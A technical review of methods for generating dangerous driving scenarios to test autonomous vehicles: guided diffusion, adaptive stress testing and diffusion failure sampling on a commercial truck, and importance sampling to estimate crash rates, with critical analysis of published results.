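### How guided diffusion works

A diffusion model generates trajectories by removing noise. During training, a developer adds random noise to a recorded trajectory in many small steps, until nothing recognisable remains. A neural network learns to predict the clean trajectory from the noisy one, the map and the recent movements of nearby vehicles. To generate a new trajectory, the simulator starts from pure noise and removes it in small steps, often 100. Different starting noise leads to different trajectories.

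Guidance adds a push at each step. In *Safe-Sim* (2024), Chang, Pittaluga and colleagues define a cost J that is low when the adversary threatens the ego vehicle, and shift each predicted trajectory in the direction that reduces it:

guided prediction = prediction − α · Σₖ · ∇J(prediction)

The gradient ∇J points in the direction the cost rises fastest, α sets the strength of the push, and Σₖ scales the push to the amount of noise at step k. The network then continues from the shifted trajectory, so later steps can smooth out some of the distortion. The network does not change, and the user can alter the cost or the strength at any time.

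Safe-Sim's cost function combines danger terms, such as distance and time to collision, with realism terms, which keep vehicles near their routes and stop them from hitting one another. The simulated vehicles replan twice a second, so the adversary can respond to the ego vehicle, whereas in CAT, SAGE and ADV-0 it follows a trajectory fixed in advance.

Safe-Sim also lets users choose the type of collision. It draws a rough path towards a front, side or rear impact, adds a limited amount of noise, and uses the diffusion model to remove it. Adding more noise makes the result closer to recorded driving but further from the requested crash.

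On nuScenes, Safe-Sim caused collisions in 43.2% of scenes and STRIVE in 36.4%. With both methods, the adversary left the road in 11.4% of scenes, but Safe-Sim's accelerations were closer to recorded ones and it took about a quarter as long as STRIVE. The percentages are consistent with a test of 44 scenes, which would mean Safe-Sim caused collisions in only three more scenes than STRIVE.

When Chang and colleagues removed the realism terms, the collision rate rose from 23.9% to 53.5%, and the share of adversaries leaving the road rose from 13.8% to 23.1%. Their realism score, which compares acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) with recorded driving, stayed at 0.58. A vehicle can leave the road smoothly, so a realism score based only on acceleration and jerk can miss an obvious fault.

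Phoolari and colleagues used their own diffusion model to measure how much stronger guidance reduces realism in 100 Waymo scenes. A greater distance from recorded driving means less realistic motion.

| Guidance | Adversary hits ego vehicle | Adversary leaves the road | Distance from recorded driving | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 18.9% | 2.8% | 0.53 | 4.2 m/s |
| Medium | 33.6% | 3.9% | 0.58 | 6.1 m/s |
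| Strong | 47.8% | 5.8% | 0.66 | 7.8 m/s |

Collisions rose two and a half times while off-road driving doubled. The table does not show how many of the additional collisions involved an adversary that had left the road.

### The cost of steering

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation as Evolution*, express the price of guidance as a KL divergence. The reasoning is easiest to follow for a single step. Without guidance, a denoising step moves the trajectory to a predicted point plus random noise with standard deviation s. Guidance shifts that point by a distance d. The KL divergence between two bell curves of equal width whose centres lie d apart is

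d² / (2s²)

A push that is small compared with the noise costs little, because the unguided model could easily have produced the same step by chance. Adding up the costs of all the steps, and making the steps very short, gives the identity that Guo and colleagues use:

KL(P_u ‖ P) = E [ ∫ ½ · ‖u(t) / g(t)‖² dt ]

P is the unguided model, P_u is the guided one, u(t) is the push at time t, and g(t) is the strength of the noise. The right-hand side is the average steering energy. A push of a tenth of the noise's standard deviation at each of 100 steps gives 100 × 0.005 = 0.5. Doubling every push quadruples the energy to 2. Combining the original pushes into a single shift of ten standard deviations at one step gives 50.

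Guo and colleagues then look for the steering that minimises

average cost of the outcome + λ · steering energy

The loss for an outcome is low when the ego vehicle fails, and λ is the penalty per unit of KL divergence from ordinary driving. An extra unit of divergence is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers the loss by more than λ.

The four-trajectory example, with the returns used for ADV-0, shows how λ weighs harm against realism. An adversary that stays in lane half the time and cuts in tightly the other half has a KL divergence of 1.67 and gives the ego vehicle an average return of 35. Replacing the cut-ins with swerves lowers the return to 32.5 but raises the divergence to 3.96. That adds 2.5 points of harm for 2.29 units of divergence, which is worthwhile only if λ is below 1.09. ADV-0's temperature τ had the same threshold. λ and τ are nearly the same quantity because, with unrestricted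 steering, the best guided distribution is essentially ADV-0's ideal adversary with λ in place of τ.

The identity counts every intermediate step, so the finished trajectories differ from ordinary driving by at most the steering energy.

### Experiments with Evaluation as Evolution

Users of the working system set η, the strength of the push towards danger, rather than setting λ directly. A separate push of fixed strength keeps vehicles on the road and within physical limits. Guo and colleagues do not report the resulting KL divergence. Partway through denoising, their method also blends the trajectories with a rough plan of the intended crash, a step they call anchoring. The identity does not include the shift this causes. The mathematics therefore explains the design, but does not show how far the tested scenarios moved from ordinary driving.

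The system steers only a few vehicles. To choose them, it first simulates the scene without an attack and finds the groups of vehicles with the shortest times to collision. A small language model then rejects poor candidates, such as parked cars that block nobody. The selected vehicles can form a chain, in which a distant car disturbs a second car, which then disturbs the ego vehicle.

In the main comparison on nuScenes, a higher realism score means speeds and accelerations are closer to recorded driving. CTG is a guided diffusion model for controllable traffic. Guo and colleagues extended Safe-Sim to steer several vehicles.

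| System | Collisions | Realism score | Simulations with off-road driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTG | 1.2% | 0.801 | 0.20% |
| STRIVE | 51.3% | 0.612 | 3.31% |
| Safe-Sim, extended | 37.1% | 0.739 | 0.26% |
| Evaluation as Evolution | 60.3% | 0.743 | 0.14% |

Evaluation as Evolution beat STRIVE and Safe-Sim on all three measures, so neither is on the Pareto front for these four systems. CTG is on it because its realism score was higher, although it caused almost no collisions. On nuPlan, a larger dataset that the traffic model had not been trained on, Evaluation as Evolution had a collision rate of 78.6%, compared with 57.1% for Safe-Sim, and its realism was again slightly better.

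Further tests isolated the effects of the method's parts. With only the push towards danger, collisions occurred in 87.9% of simulations, but the realism score fell to 0.729 and off-road driving rose to 1.44%. Adding the push towards feasible driving cut collisions to 51.4% and off-road driving to 0.10%, and raised realism to 0.746. Anchoring then increased collisions to 57.1% and realism to 0.785, but also increased off-road driving to 0.31%. The choice of vehicles mattered as much. Steering random vehicles caused collisions in 28.6% of simulations, compared with 53.6% for the selected ones. Many of these percentages are multiples of 1/35, which suggests small samples. If there were 35 simulations, anchoring added two collisions.

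Guo and colleagues also fine-tuned a rule-based driving system on the generated scenarios. In scenes not used for tuning, its failure rate fell by 30% to 37.5%. They report that its average acceleration in those scenes fell by up to 131%. A fall of more than 100% is possible only if braking counts as negative acceleration, so the figure does not show whether the ride became smoother.

### What faster generation changes

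A diffusion model that needs 100 network evaluations for every plan is slow in closed-loop simulation, which requires many plans. *RiskFlow* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the 100 evaluations with one. Its network learns the average direction from noise to a finished sequence of accelerations and turning rates, so it can generate the sequence in one step. Guidance then changes the finished sequence through 30 small adjustments.

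RiskFlow took 48.6 seconds per scene, compared with 1.7 minutes for CTG and, for two other diffusion models, 3.8 minutes for CCDiff and 18.2 minutes for CTG++. RiskFlow is only about twice as fast as CTG, even though it needs a hundredth of the network evaluations to generate a plan, because the adjustments and the simulation still take time. At 48.6 seconds each, a million training scenarios run one after another would take a year and a half, compared with 39 days for CAT, although the two systems ran in different simulations and on different tasks.

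The change in method also removes a safeguard. In ordinary guided diffusion, the network continues to refine a trajectory after each change made by guidance. In RiskFlow, no network trained on recordings corrects the final adjustments, and the steering-cost identity no longer applies. Realism depends on the vehicle's equations of motion, a penalty for leaving the road and the small size of the adjustments. These seem to be enough for the usual measures of realism. With five steered vehicles and the same kinds of guidance, RiskFlow's motion was closer to recorded driving than a diffusion model's (a distance of 7.7 compared with 11.1).

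The evidence that RiskFlow creates danger is much weaker. Li and colleagues tested its parts in 100 scenes, and these are the results with five steered vehicles:

| Guidance | Scenes with a collision | Time spent off the road |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 2.03% |
| Towards danger only | 45% | 2.06% |
| Towards the road only | 44% | 0.89% |
| Both | 46% | 0.89% |

The unguided model caused the most collisions at every number of steered vehicles tested. Adding the danger term to the road guidance led to collisions in only one or two more scenes per 100. The measure counts a crash between any two vehicles, so many of the collisions may be mistakes by the traffic model rather than tests of the ego vehicle. The danger term has a similar weakness because it pulls each steered vehicle towards the nearest other vehicle, which need not be the ego vehicle.

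Phoolari and colleagues gain speed differently, by starting from a motion predictor's forecasts instead of pure noise. With guidance for safe driving, each plan took 129 milliseconds using five denoising steps, compared with 526 using 25. Using five steps also produced more realistic motion.

### Where to set the balance

An adjustable setting lets a tester see how much realism is lost as scenarios become more dangerous, but it does not determine how much realism to give up. Nie and colleagues argue that no single setting would be right, because a stress test may call for extreme scenarios, while training needs scenarios that are challenging but realistic.

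That answer explains why the control should be adjustable, but not what value to use. Their training schedule also fits it poorly, because it ends at a danger weight of 1, the setting they use for their most aggressive tests. Guo and colleagues likewise propose starting with weak attacks and strengthening them as the policy improves. Both schedules suggest that the order of difficulty matters in training, as well as the level.

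When the scenarios are for training, developers can train policies at several settings and choose the setting whose policy performs best in traffic that no attack generator produced. Nie and colleagues compared trained policies in a similar way in their temperature study for ADV-0. Testers cannot choose a setting by its results, because a higher collision rate may come from better attacks or from less plausible ones. They need a separate standard for plausibility, such as a limit on how hard the adversary may brake, or a judgement about which crashes a competent driver could have avoided. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the ego vehicle was not at fault in some of Safe-Sim's collisions.

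A weight that suits one ego vehicle may not suit another. At a danger weight of 1, SAGE produced collisions with the replayed ego vehicle in 76% of scenes and with the rule-based expert in 20%. Guo et al. and Chang et al. both leave automatic adjustment to future work.

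## Stress tests of a commercial truck: frequent failures or likely ones

The systems described so far make other road users drive dangerously. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, instead distort what the ego vehicle perceives. In their tests, a car cuts in ahead of an autonomous truck, and the search changes the truck's estimate of the car's position. The sampling problem is the same, because most perception errors are harmless and testers want the rare ones that cause a crash and that a real sensor could make.

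The truck's driving software comes from Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck, and is much more complex than the driving systems used in earlier tests of the two search methods. Torc helped to fund the study and employs three of its nine authors. According to Torc's *The collaboration aims to advance autonomous trucking safety through cutting-edge AI research* (2025), the company plans to enter the market in 2027, so it has an interest in how reliable its software appears.

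### The failure distribution

A noise trajectory x lists the error added to the car's perceived position at each time step. Warner and colleagues give every noise trajectory a probability density p(x) and define the failure distribution as

p*(x | failure) ∝ p(x) · 1[collision]

The last factor is 1 if the truck hits the car and 0 otherwise, so the formula removes all harmless errors and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. In the four-trajectory example, the same rule would remove staying in lane and merging normally, leaving 99% tight cut-ins and 1% swerves. Unlike ADV-0's ideal adversary, this rule gives no extra weight to the more harmful crash. Samples from this distribution show how the truck fails, but estimating how often it fails requires importance weights.

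The density p(x) is a normal distribution centred on zero error, with a spread that grows with distance:

standard deviation along the road = 1 + 0.02 × distance ahead

standard deviation across the road = 0.2 + 0.00625 × distance to the side

For a car 50 metres ahead and 3.5 metres to the side, these are 2 metres and 0.22 metres. Warner and colleagues treat the model as the largest error that a safety specification would allow, and did not measure these values on a real sensor. They argue that a truck whose sensors meet the specification should be at least as safe as the simulated one.

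That argument considers only the size of the errors. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) argue in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* that perception errors develop over time, and that losing track of a road user for a long interval may matter more than the average error. If a driving system averages ten independent position readings, a random error of 2 metres shrinks to about 0.6 metres, but a steady error of 1 metre stays at 1 metre. A sensor could therefore meet the specification and still be more dangerous than the modelled one. The model also leaves out missed, phantom and misclassified vehicles, which Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) list in *PEM* among the main kinds of perception error.

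### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) used it to find near collisions in an aircraft warning system. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended it to driving, where deep reinforcement learning found failures that were more likely than those found by the tree search used before.

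In the truck study, a reinforcement learning agent chooses the perception error at every step and receives this reward:

- log p(a) for the error a at each step before the run ends
- 0 if the run ends in a collision
- −α − c · d if it ends without one, where d is the smallest distance between the truck and another vehicle

Lee and colleagues assume that the errors at different steps are independent, so the logarithms add up to the log-probability of the whole noise trajectory. Among runs that end in a collision, the agent therefore gets the highest reward for the one with the most likely noise.

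The penalties α and c determine how much likelihood the agent should sacrifice to cause a crash. In the main experiment, Warner and colleagues set them to 5,000 and 1,000. A run that misses the car by 2 metres therefore loses 7,000 points at the end, so a collision scores higher even if its log-probability is thousands of points lower. Lee and colleagues intend the agent to find a failure first and then make it more likely. If training stops early, the agent may have found a failure without making it more likely.

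### Diffusion-based failure sampling

Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, aim to reproduce the whole failure distribution. Their method trains a diffusion model to generate noise trajectories in repeated rounds:

1. Generate a batch of noise trajectories, at first by drawing them from p(x).
2. Simulate each one and record how close the vehicles came.
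3. Keep the least safe share of the batch.
4. Retrain the model on those trajectories and generate the next batch with it.

Unlike guided diffusion, this method changes the network itself. It needs no recordings of real crashes, and it takes the desired closest distance as an input, so testers can request closer encounters than it has produced so far.

Warner and colleagues began with 500 random noise trajectories, later added 500 from the model, and kept the least safe 30% in each round. If each round shifted the search exactly to the runs it selected, two rounds would reach the most dangerous 9% of ordinary runs (30% of 30%), and about 12 would reach the most dangerous one in a million. Requesting ever closer encounters can speed this up, but a failure rare enough to need this method may still take many rounds to find.

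### Results for the truck

After 1,000 training runs for each method, Warner and colleagues compared the methods with ordinary random noise. The cost covers renting a cloud computer at $1.20 an hour during the evaluation.

| Method | Runs | Collisions | Mean log-probability | Cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random noise | 2,000 | 0% | – | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | $0.023 |
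| Diffusion sampling | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | $0.518 |

The commercial system had no collisions in 2,000 ordinary runs, but its true collision rate could still be as high as about 0.15%, by the 3/p rule given earlier. The Intelligent Driver Model, which Warner and colleagues tested for comparison, collided in 40.1% of runs with random noise, although at low relative speeds. This supports their view that the commercial system is much harder to break than those in earlier studies.

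Stress testing produced about 30 times as many collisions per run as diffusion sampling, and each collision cost less than a twentieth as much. Including training, each collision in the evaluation cost about $0.06 with stress testing and $2.24 with diffusion sampling. Paying an engineer to examine a collision would cost far more than either, so its lower computing cost is a weak reason to choose stress testing.

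The log-probabilities are higher for diffusion sampling. The gap of 1,380 corresponds to a factor of about 10⁵⁹⁹ in probability density. The factor is so large because small differences multiply over many steps. For example, a factor of about 4 at each of 1,000 steps would produce it.

Stress testing should have had the higher log-probability, because it is designed to find the most likely failure, while diffusion sampling aims for typical failures and not only the likeliest one. The stress-testing agent's average log-probability was −4,506 during training and −2,870 afterwards, so the agent may still have been improving when training stopped.

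### What the log-probabilities leave out

Each log-probability is a sum over time steps, and a collision ends the sum early. If ordinary noise contributes −2 per step, a full run of 800 steps scores −1,600, while a run that collides after 600 steps scores −1,200 with equally ordinary noise. Warner and colleagues describe the failures from diffusion sampling as about as likely as ordinary runs, but acknowledge that the ordinary runs cover the whole simulation. The comparison therefore makes the failures look more likely than they are. Dividing each sum by its number of steps would remove most of this bias.

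The difference in length matters less when comparing the two search methods, because both sums stop at the collision. Length alone would explain the gap only if the collisions found by stress testing came nearly twice as late. Stress testing's evaluation runs took longer to compute, an average of 66 seconds compared with 47, so length may explain part of the gap.

This density depends on the size of each error but not on its direction. Suppose the truck perceives the car one standard deviation too far to the left at each of 100 steps. The log-density for these sideways errors is the same as the average for 100 random ones. But if the errors were independent, the chance of 100 in a row to the left would be about 1 in 10³⁰. An agent can therefore introduce a steady bias without lowering its reward for likelihood. A real sensor might well have such a bias, for instance because of poor calibration,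 so the noise could be plausible even though it is practically impossible under the model.

### How the settings change the balance

Before the main experiment, Warner and colleagues changed one stress-testing setting at a time and trained each version for 300 runs. Some of the results are below. Batch size is the number of stored examples used in each update, and buffer size is how much past experience the agent keeps.

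| Change from the default | Collisions | Mean log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | −5,360 |
| Penalty α of 500 instead of 10,000 | 45% | −2,465 |
| Penalty α of 1,000 | 72% | −2,124 |
| Penalty α of 5,000 | 55% | −3,951 |
| Learning rate of 0.001 instead of 0.0003 | 3% | −1,186 |
| Learning rate of 0.00005 | 3% | −1,885 |
| Batch size of 16 instead of 64 | 100% | −4,015 |
| Buffer size of 10,000 instead of 100,000 | 98% | −3,861 |
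| Buffer size of 1,000,000 | 98% | −3,182 |

A lower penalty for missing the car gave fewer but more likely collisions, as expected from the reward formula. With the two unusual learning rates, stress testing gave almost the same collision rate as diffusion sampling, and log-probabilities in a similar range. The difference between the methods in the main experiment is therefore partly due to the settings used. However, an agent that collides in only 3% of its training runs may have failed to learn, so these settings are not necessarily better.

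The sweep is too small to identify the best values. Making the buffer ten times smaller raised the log-probability by about 1,500, and making it ten times larger raised it by about 2,200. The collision rate fell from 72% to 55% when α rose from 1,000 to 5,000. These irregular results suggest that chance differences between training runs are large. Warner and colleagues conclude that the choice of values depends on whether testers care most about collision rate, likelihood or severity.

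### Loss of variety

Warner and colleagues report that stress testing tends towards mode collapse, in which a search keeps finding versions of one failure. They examined 300 collisions from the stress tests with principal component analysis, which looks for a few patterns that combine to reproduce most of the variation in the data. The errors across the road followed a consistent pattern. Errors along the road varied more, and the first three patterns accounted for only 40% of the variation.

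They then grouped the patterns into three clusters and converted each cluster back into a noise trajectory, which they call an eigenfailure. These trajectories caused collisions in every scenario tested. An engineer can therefore study three examples instead of 300 recordings, and replay those three after changing the software.

In one eigenfailure pattern, the agent also wasted effort by first pushing the car's perceived position to the right, when an error to the left is needed to cause the crash. Warner and colleagues attribute this to the agent trying to maximise log-probability. That cannot be the full explanation, because the noise model assigns equal density to left and right errors of the same size, and the highest density to zero error.

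Warner and colleagues applied the analysis only to stress testing, so it does not show that diffusion sampling found more varied failures. Diffusion sampling's nine collisions would also be too few for a reliable comparison. *SimFusion* (2026), which presents another testing method, measures variety directly. Its tests include a cut-in with Autoware, an open-source driving system, and the method's failure coverage averaged 94% across all scenarios.

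The experiment also covers little variety in traffic. Warner and colleagues trained both methods on one base scenario. They then moved the cut-in 5 metres closer or further away and ran the trained stress-testing agent 100 times in each version. Every run ended in a collision. The weakness therefore does not depend on one exact distance, but the test provides little evidence about other roads, speeds or manoeuvres.

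### Which collisions were avoidable

Warner and colleagues sorted the nine collisions from diffusion sampling by the braking needed to prevent them. For a truck approaching a car in the same lane, the required deceleration is

(closing speed)² ÷ (2 × gap)

If this exceeded 7 m/s², roughly the truck's maximum, they classified the collision as unavoidable. They classified four collisions this way and the other five as planner failures. Another ten runs were near misses, with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds.

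The label "unavoidable" is too strong. On average, time to collision fell below 1.5 seconds at 2.24 seconds before impact, but the required braking did not pass the limit until 0.23 seconds before impact. A truck closing at 15 m/s with 1.5 seconds to collision needs to brake at 5 m/s². Some of these crashes may therefore have become unavoidable because the truck was using a false position for the car and braked too late. The label "planner failure" is ambiguous, since the planner was responding to false positions. The permitted error could be too large, or the planner could leave too little margin for it.

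The split is also very uncertain because there were only nine collisions. Five out of nine is 56%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 21% to 86%.

Warner and colleagues do not report the same split for stress testing, although it matters for choosing between the methods. Stress testing caused about 284 collisions in 300 runs. If 2% of them were avoidable, it would have found as many useful failures as diffusion sampling.

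In earlier work, *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) tested a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. With the standard reward, most collisions were not the car's fault, and in one example the pedestrian walked into its side. When they rewarded only collisions that followed improper driving, in most of the failures found the car had driven improperly more than a quarter of the time. They also tried a bonus for failures that differed from earlier ones, to counter the loss of variety. Warner and colleagues mention such additions, but their reward includes neither.

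### Results on simpler systems

Diffusion sampling had caused far more failures in earlier experiments. Delecki and colleagues tested both methods on a rule-based car crossing an intersection, where ordinary noise caused a failure about once in 5,000 runs. They counted any approach closer than a set distance as a failure. To measure coverage, they collected 1,000 failures by ordinary random sampling and calculated the share that had a generated failure nearby.

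| Result | Intersection | Truck |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs for each method | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Failures, adaptive stress testing | 85% | 94.6% |
| Failures, diffusion sampling | 57% | 3.1% |
| Coverage, adaptive stress testing | 0.05 | – |
| Coverage, diffusion sampling | 0.88 | – |

The intersection results are much better evidence that stress testing loses variety. It produced failures more often than diffusion sampling did, but those failures came close to only 5% of the genuine ones.

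The drop from 57% to 3.1% may be due to the truck's more robust software, the smaller amount of training or both. Warner and colleagues say they couldn't train for longer because simulation time was limited. At 47 seconds per run, 100,000 runs would take 54 days on one machine and cost about $1,550, which a truck manufacturer could afford.

A model with a low failure rate can still have high coverage. Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, trained a similar model on an intersection with varying starting positions and speeds. Its failure rate ranged from 0.5% to 21%, depending on which direction the other car came from. When that car came from the north, the model had its lowest failure rate but its highest coverage, 0.90. A simpler method caused nearly three times as many failures in that case but had a coverage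 of only 0.48. Wang and colleagues explain that a model covering many kinds of failure must also try noise that is less certain to cause one.

It is unknown whether the truck results follow this pattern, because measuring coverage requires a large set of failures found by ordinary sampling. Even at a failure rate of 0.15%, collecting 1,000 failures would take about 667,000 runs, or a year on one machine.

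## Dense reinforcement learning: keeping probabilities to estimate crash rates

The truck tests found collisions but did not estimate how often the truck would crash on the road. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, argue that showing autonomous vehicles benefit society requires an unbiased estimate of their overall crash rate. O'Kelly and colleagues make the more practical point that engineers need to know how likely a failure is before deciding how urgently to fix it.

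Both groups therefore want to count a rare scenario at its natural probability, even when a tester produces it on purpose. They use importance sampling, which draws dangerous scenarios more often than they occur naturally and then corrects the result with importance weights.

### How importance sampling recovers the crash rate

Let p(Y) be the natural probability of a trajectory and q(Y) its probability under the tester's sampling. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(Y) leaves the crash probability unchanged:

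P(crash) = Σ p(Y) · 1[crash in Y] = Σ q(Y) · [p(Y)/q(Y)] · 1[crash in Y]

The last sum is an average over trajectories drawn from q. A tester can therefore draw n trajectories from q, simulate each one and calculate

P(crash) ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ [p(Yᵢ)/q(Yᵢ)] · 1[crash in Yᵢ]

In the four-trajectory example, the ego vehicle crashes in the tight cut-in and the swerve, so its true crash rate is 0.01. Suppose a tester makes both far more common and runs 1,000 simulations, with each behaviour appearing exactly as often as expected.

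| What the neighbouring car does | p | q | Weight p/q | Runs | Weighted crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in its lane | 0.90 | 0.20 | 4.5 | 200 | 0 |
| Merges normally | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 200 | 0 |
| Cuts in tightly | 0.0099 | 0.50 | 0.0198 | 500 | 9.9 |
| Swerves across at an almost impossible angle | 0.0001 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 100 | 0.1 |

The ego vehicle crashes in 600 runs, but the weights of those runs add up to 10, which gives the correct crash rate of 10/1,000 = 0.01. The standard error is about 3% of the rate. With 1,000 ordinary simulations it would be 31%, and it would take about 100,000 ordinary simulations to match the precision of importance sampling.

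### How many runs ordinary simulation needs

If the true crash rate is μ, the estimate from n ordinary runs has a standard error of √(μ(1 − μ)/n). For a 95% chance that the estimate falls within a relative error ε of the true rate, 1.96 standard errors must equal εμ, so

n = 1.96² · (1 − μ) / (με²) ≈ 3.84 / (με²)

The simpler formula given earlier, 1/(pε²), sets a single standard error equal to ε.

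Multiplying n by μ gives the number of crashes the tester has to observe, 3.84/ε². This is about 384 for an error of 10% and 43 for 30%, however rare crashes are. Human drivers in Michigan have three crashes per million miles, and at that rate observing 384 crashes requires about 128 million miles.

### When q misses a way to crash

Importance sampling is unbiased only if q gives some probability to every crash that can happen under p. Suppose the tester's search has converged on the swerve, and under q the car swerves in 50% of runs and stays in lane in the other 50%. Each swerve has a weight of 0.0002, so 500 swerves in 1,000 runs give an estimated rate of 0.0001, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.000094 to 0.000106. Despite hundreds of crashes and a narrow interval, the estimate is 100 times too low because q never produces the tight cut-in.

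Giving the cut-in a tiny probability makes the method unbiased, so the average estimate over many tests is correct. This helps little in practice because hardly any single test produces an accurate estimate. If q produces the cut-in once in 10,000 draws, about 90% of 1,000-run tests contain none, and their estimated rate is still near 0.0001. In a test that contains one, the cut-in has a weight of 99 and the estimated rate is about 0.1, ten times too high.

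Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, warn that standard diagnostic checks can miss such an underestimate. They instead estimate an upper bound on the crash rate. A neural network learns a region that contains every failure, and the tester then estimates the probability of that whole region. If the network learns poorly, the region is too large, so the bound is higher than necessary but still correct.

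The guarantee holds only if raising any input never turns a failure into a success. Harder braking by the car ahead usually meets this condition. The speed of a car approaching an intersection may not, because a faster car can clear the intersection before the ego vehicle arrives.

*Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2024) estimates failure probabilities without using q. The method starts with ordinary simulations and discards those that stay furthest from failure. It replaces each discarded run with a copy of a more dangerous one, re-simulated from the moment that run crossed the current danger threshold. Repeating this with stricter thresholds divides a rare event into more common steps. For example, four steps that each have a probability of one in ten give a failure probability of one in 10,000.

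This estimate converges on the true rate as the number of runs grows, but Innes and Ramamoorthy note that there is no such guarantee of learning a good q. In their lane-change tests, splitting gave better estimates than importance sampling and used fewer simulations. Splitting requires a simulator that can restart from the middle of a run, so it can't be used on a test track.

### O'Kelly and colleagues' cross-entropy search

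Earlier studies had applied importance sampling to simple lane changes and car-following. O'Kelly and colleagues applied it to a complete driving system that used rendered camera images and lidar data to produce steering and speed commands. The ego vehicle drove with five other cars on a simulated 2-kilometre stretch of Californian motorway. The other cars' driving models were trained on recordings of the same road. The study defined a dangerous event as a time to collision below a threshold, so its results are not crash rates per mile.

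The ideal q is the failure distribution from the truck study, which contains only dangerous scenarios, in their natural proportions. Every sample from it would have a weight equal to the probability the tester wants to know, so a single run would give the exact answer. But the tester would need to know that probability already to construct this distribution.

O'Kelly and colleagues approximate the ideal q with the cross-entropy method:

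1. Draw scenarios from the current q, starting with natural traffic.
2. Simulate them and keep the most dangerous 1%.
3. Weight these by p/q, so that the search favours likely failures over unlikely ones.
4. Move q towards the weighted set and repeat.

The search can change the other cars' starting positions, angles and speeds, and 404 parameters of the neural network that drives them. O'Kelly and colleagues let the average of each network parameter shift by no more than 0.01, to keep the driving reasonably human and the weights numerically stable. Under the resulting q, the other cars boxed in the ego vehicle, and those behind it started 20% faster.

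The table gives the estimated number of dangerous events per 100,000 runs for the camera-based system, with standard errors. Each estimate used 50,000 runs.

| Time to collision below | Cross-entropy search | Ordinary simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 s | 5.9 ± 1.8 | 11.3 ± 4.6 |
| 0.23 s | 13.0 ± 2.9 | 20.6 ± 6.2 |
| 0.24 s | 19.0 ± 3.1 | 43.2 ± 9.0 |
| 0.25 s | 45.2 ± 13.5 | 67.5 ± 11.3 |

Importance sampling reduced the variance by a factor of about six for the rarest event, but was no more precise than ordinary simulation for the most common one. O'Kelly and colleagues describe its estimates as better calibrated, but they were lower than ordinary simulation's at all four thresholds, and at 0.24 seconds the gap was about 2.5 standard errors. This may be chance, particularly as the four rows share the same runs. The estimates would also be too low if q had missed some of the ways to fail.

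The search also requires simulation runs. It took 20,000 for the camera-based system, which the gain in precision justified. In an earlier experiment with a simpler driving system, the search took 500,000 runs and the estimate another 100,000. Using all 600,000 for ordinary simulation would have made the standard error about half as large.

*A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (Sarkar and Czarnecki, 2019) makes q easier to interpret by searching over driving styles. Its cut-in model has three settings that control how much a driver cares about the gap, the time to collision and making progress. A negative setting makes the driver prefer the worse option. The search shows which style leads to failures, such as cutting in fast and close. Sarkar and Czarnecki report that their method was 33% faster than the cross-entropy method.

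### Changing only the critical moments

Importance sampling becomes unreliable in long drives with many vehicles, because each changed decision contributes its own ratio p/q and the ratios multiply. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, cite a lower limit on the resulting variance:

variance per run ≥ P(crash)² · (exp[KL(q* ‖ q)] − 1)

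Here q* is the ideal distribution. If each decision adds 0.01 to the KL divergence, the factor is about 0.1 for a drive with 10 decisions and about 22,000 for a drive with 1,000. The longer drive could then need 200,000 times as many runs for the same relative precision.

Most crashes involve only one or two vehicles and a few seconds of driving. Feng and colleagues therefore let all the background vehicles drive naturally most of the time and change one vehicle's behaviour at critical moments. They call the result a naturalistic and adversarial driving environment.

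At each one-second step, the simulator scores every possible manoeuvre u of every nearby vehicle in the current situation s:

V(u|s) = P(u|s) · P(crash | s, u)

The first factor is how often real drivers make the manoeuvre. The second is the chance that it leads to a crash, which Feng and colleagues estimate with a simple stand-in for the ego vehicle. If every score is zero, all vehicles act naturally. Otherwise, the simulator adds up each vehicle's scores and picks the vehicle with the highest total, C. It then draws that vehicle's manoeuvre from

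q(u|s) = ε · P(u|s) + (1 − ε) · V(u|s)/C

The parameter ε is the share of natural driving, and Feng and colleagues recommend 0.5. In the four-trajectory example, this setting produces tight cut-ins in 50% of draws and swerves in 0.5%. Both are about 50 times as common as before, but the cut-in is still 99 times as likely as the swerve. The scores depend on whether a crash happens, not how harmful it is, so they don't favour the swerve, whereas ADV-0's formula does at low temperatures.

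The natural share protects against errors in the stand-in. If the stand-in wrongly predicts that the ego vehicle will survive the cut-in, q still produces the cut-in half as often as real drivers do. The weight at a single critical moment is therefore at most 1/ε, or 2. But weights multiply over a drive, so ten critical moments could give a weight of up to 1,024.

Feng and colleagues tested two simulated vehicles in 400-metre runs on a motorway. They continued until the confidence interval extended no more than 30% either side of the estimate.

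| Vehicle tested | Miles per crash | Runs, natural traffic | Runs, adversarial environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 513,000 | 43.9 million | 87,400 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 1.54 million | 141 million | 23,200 |

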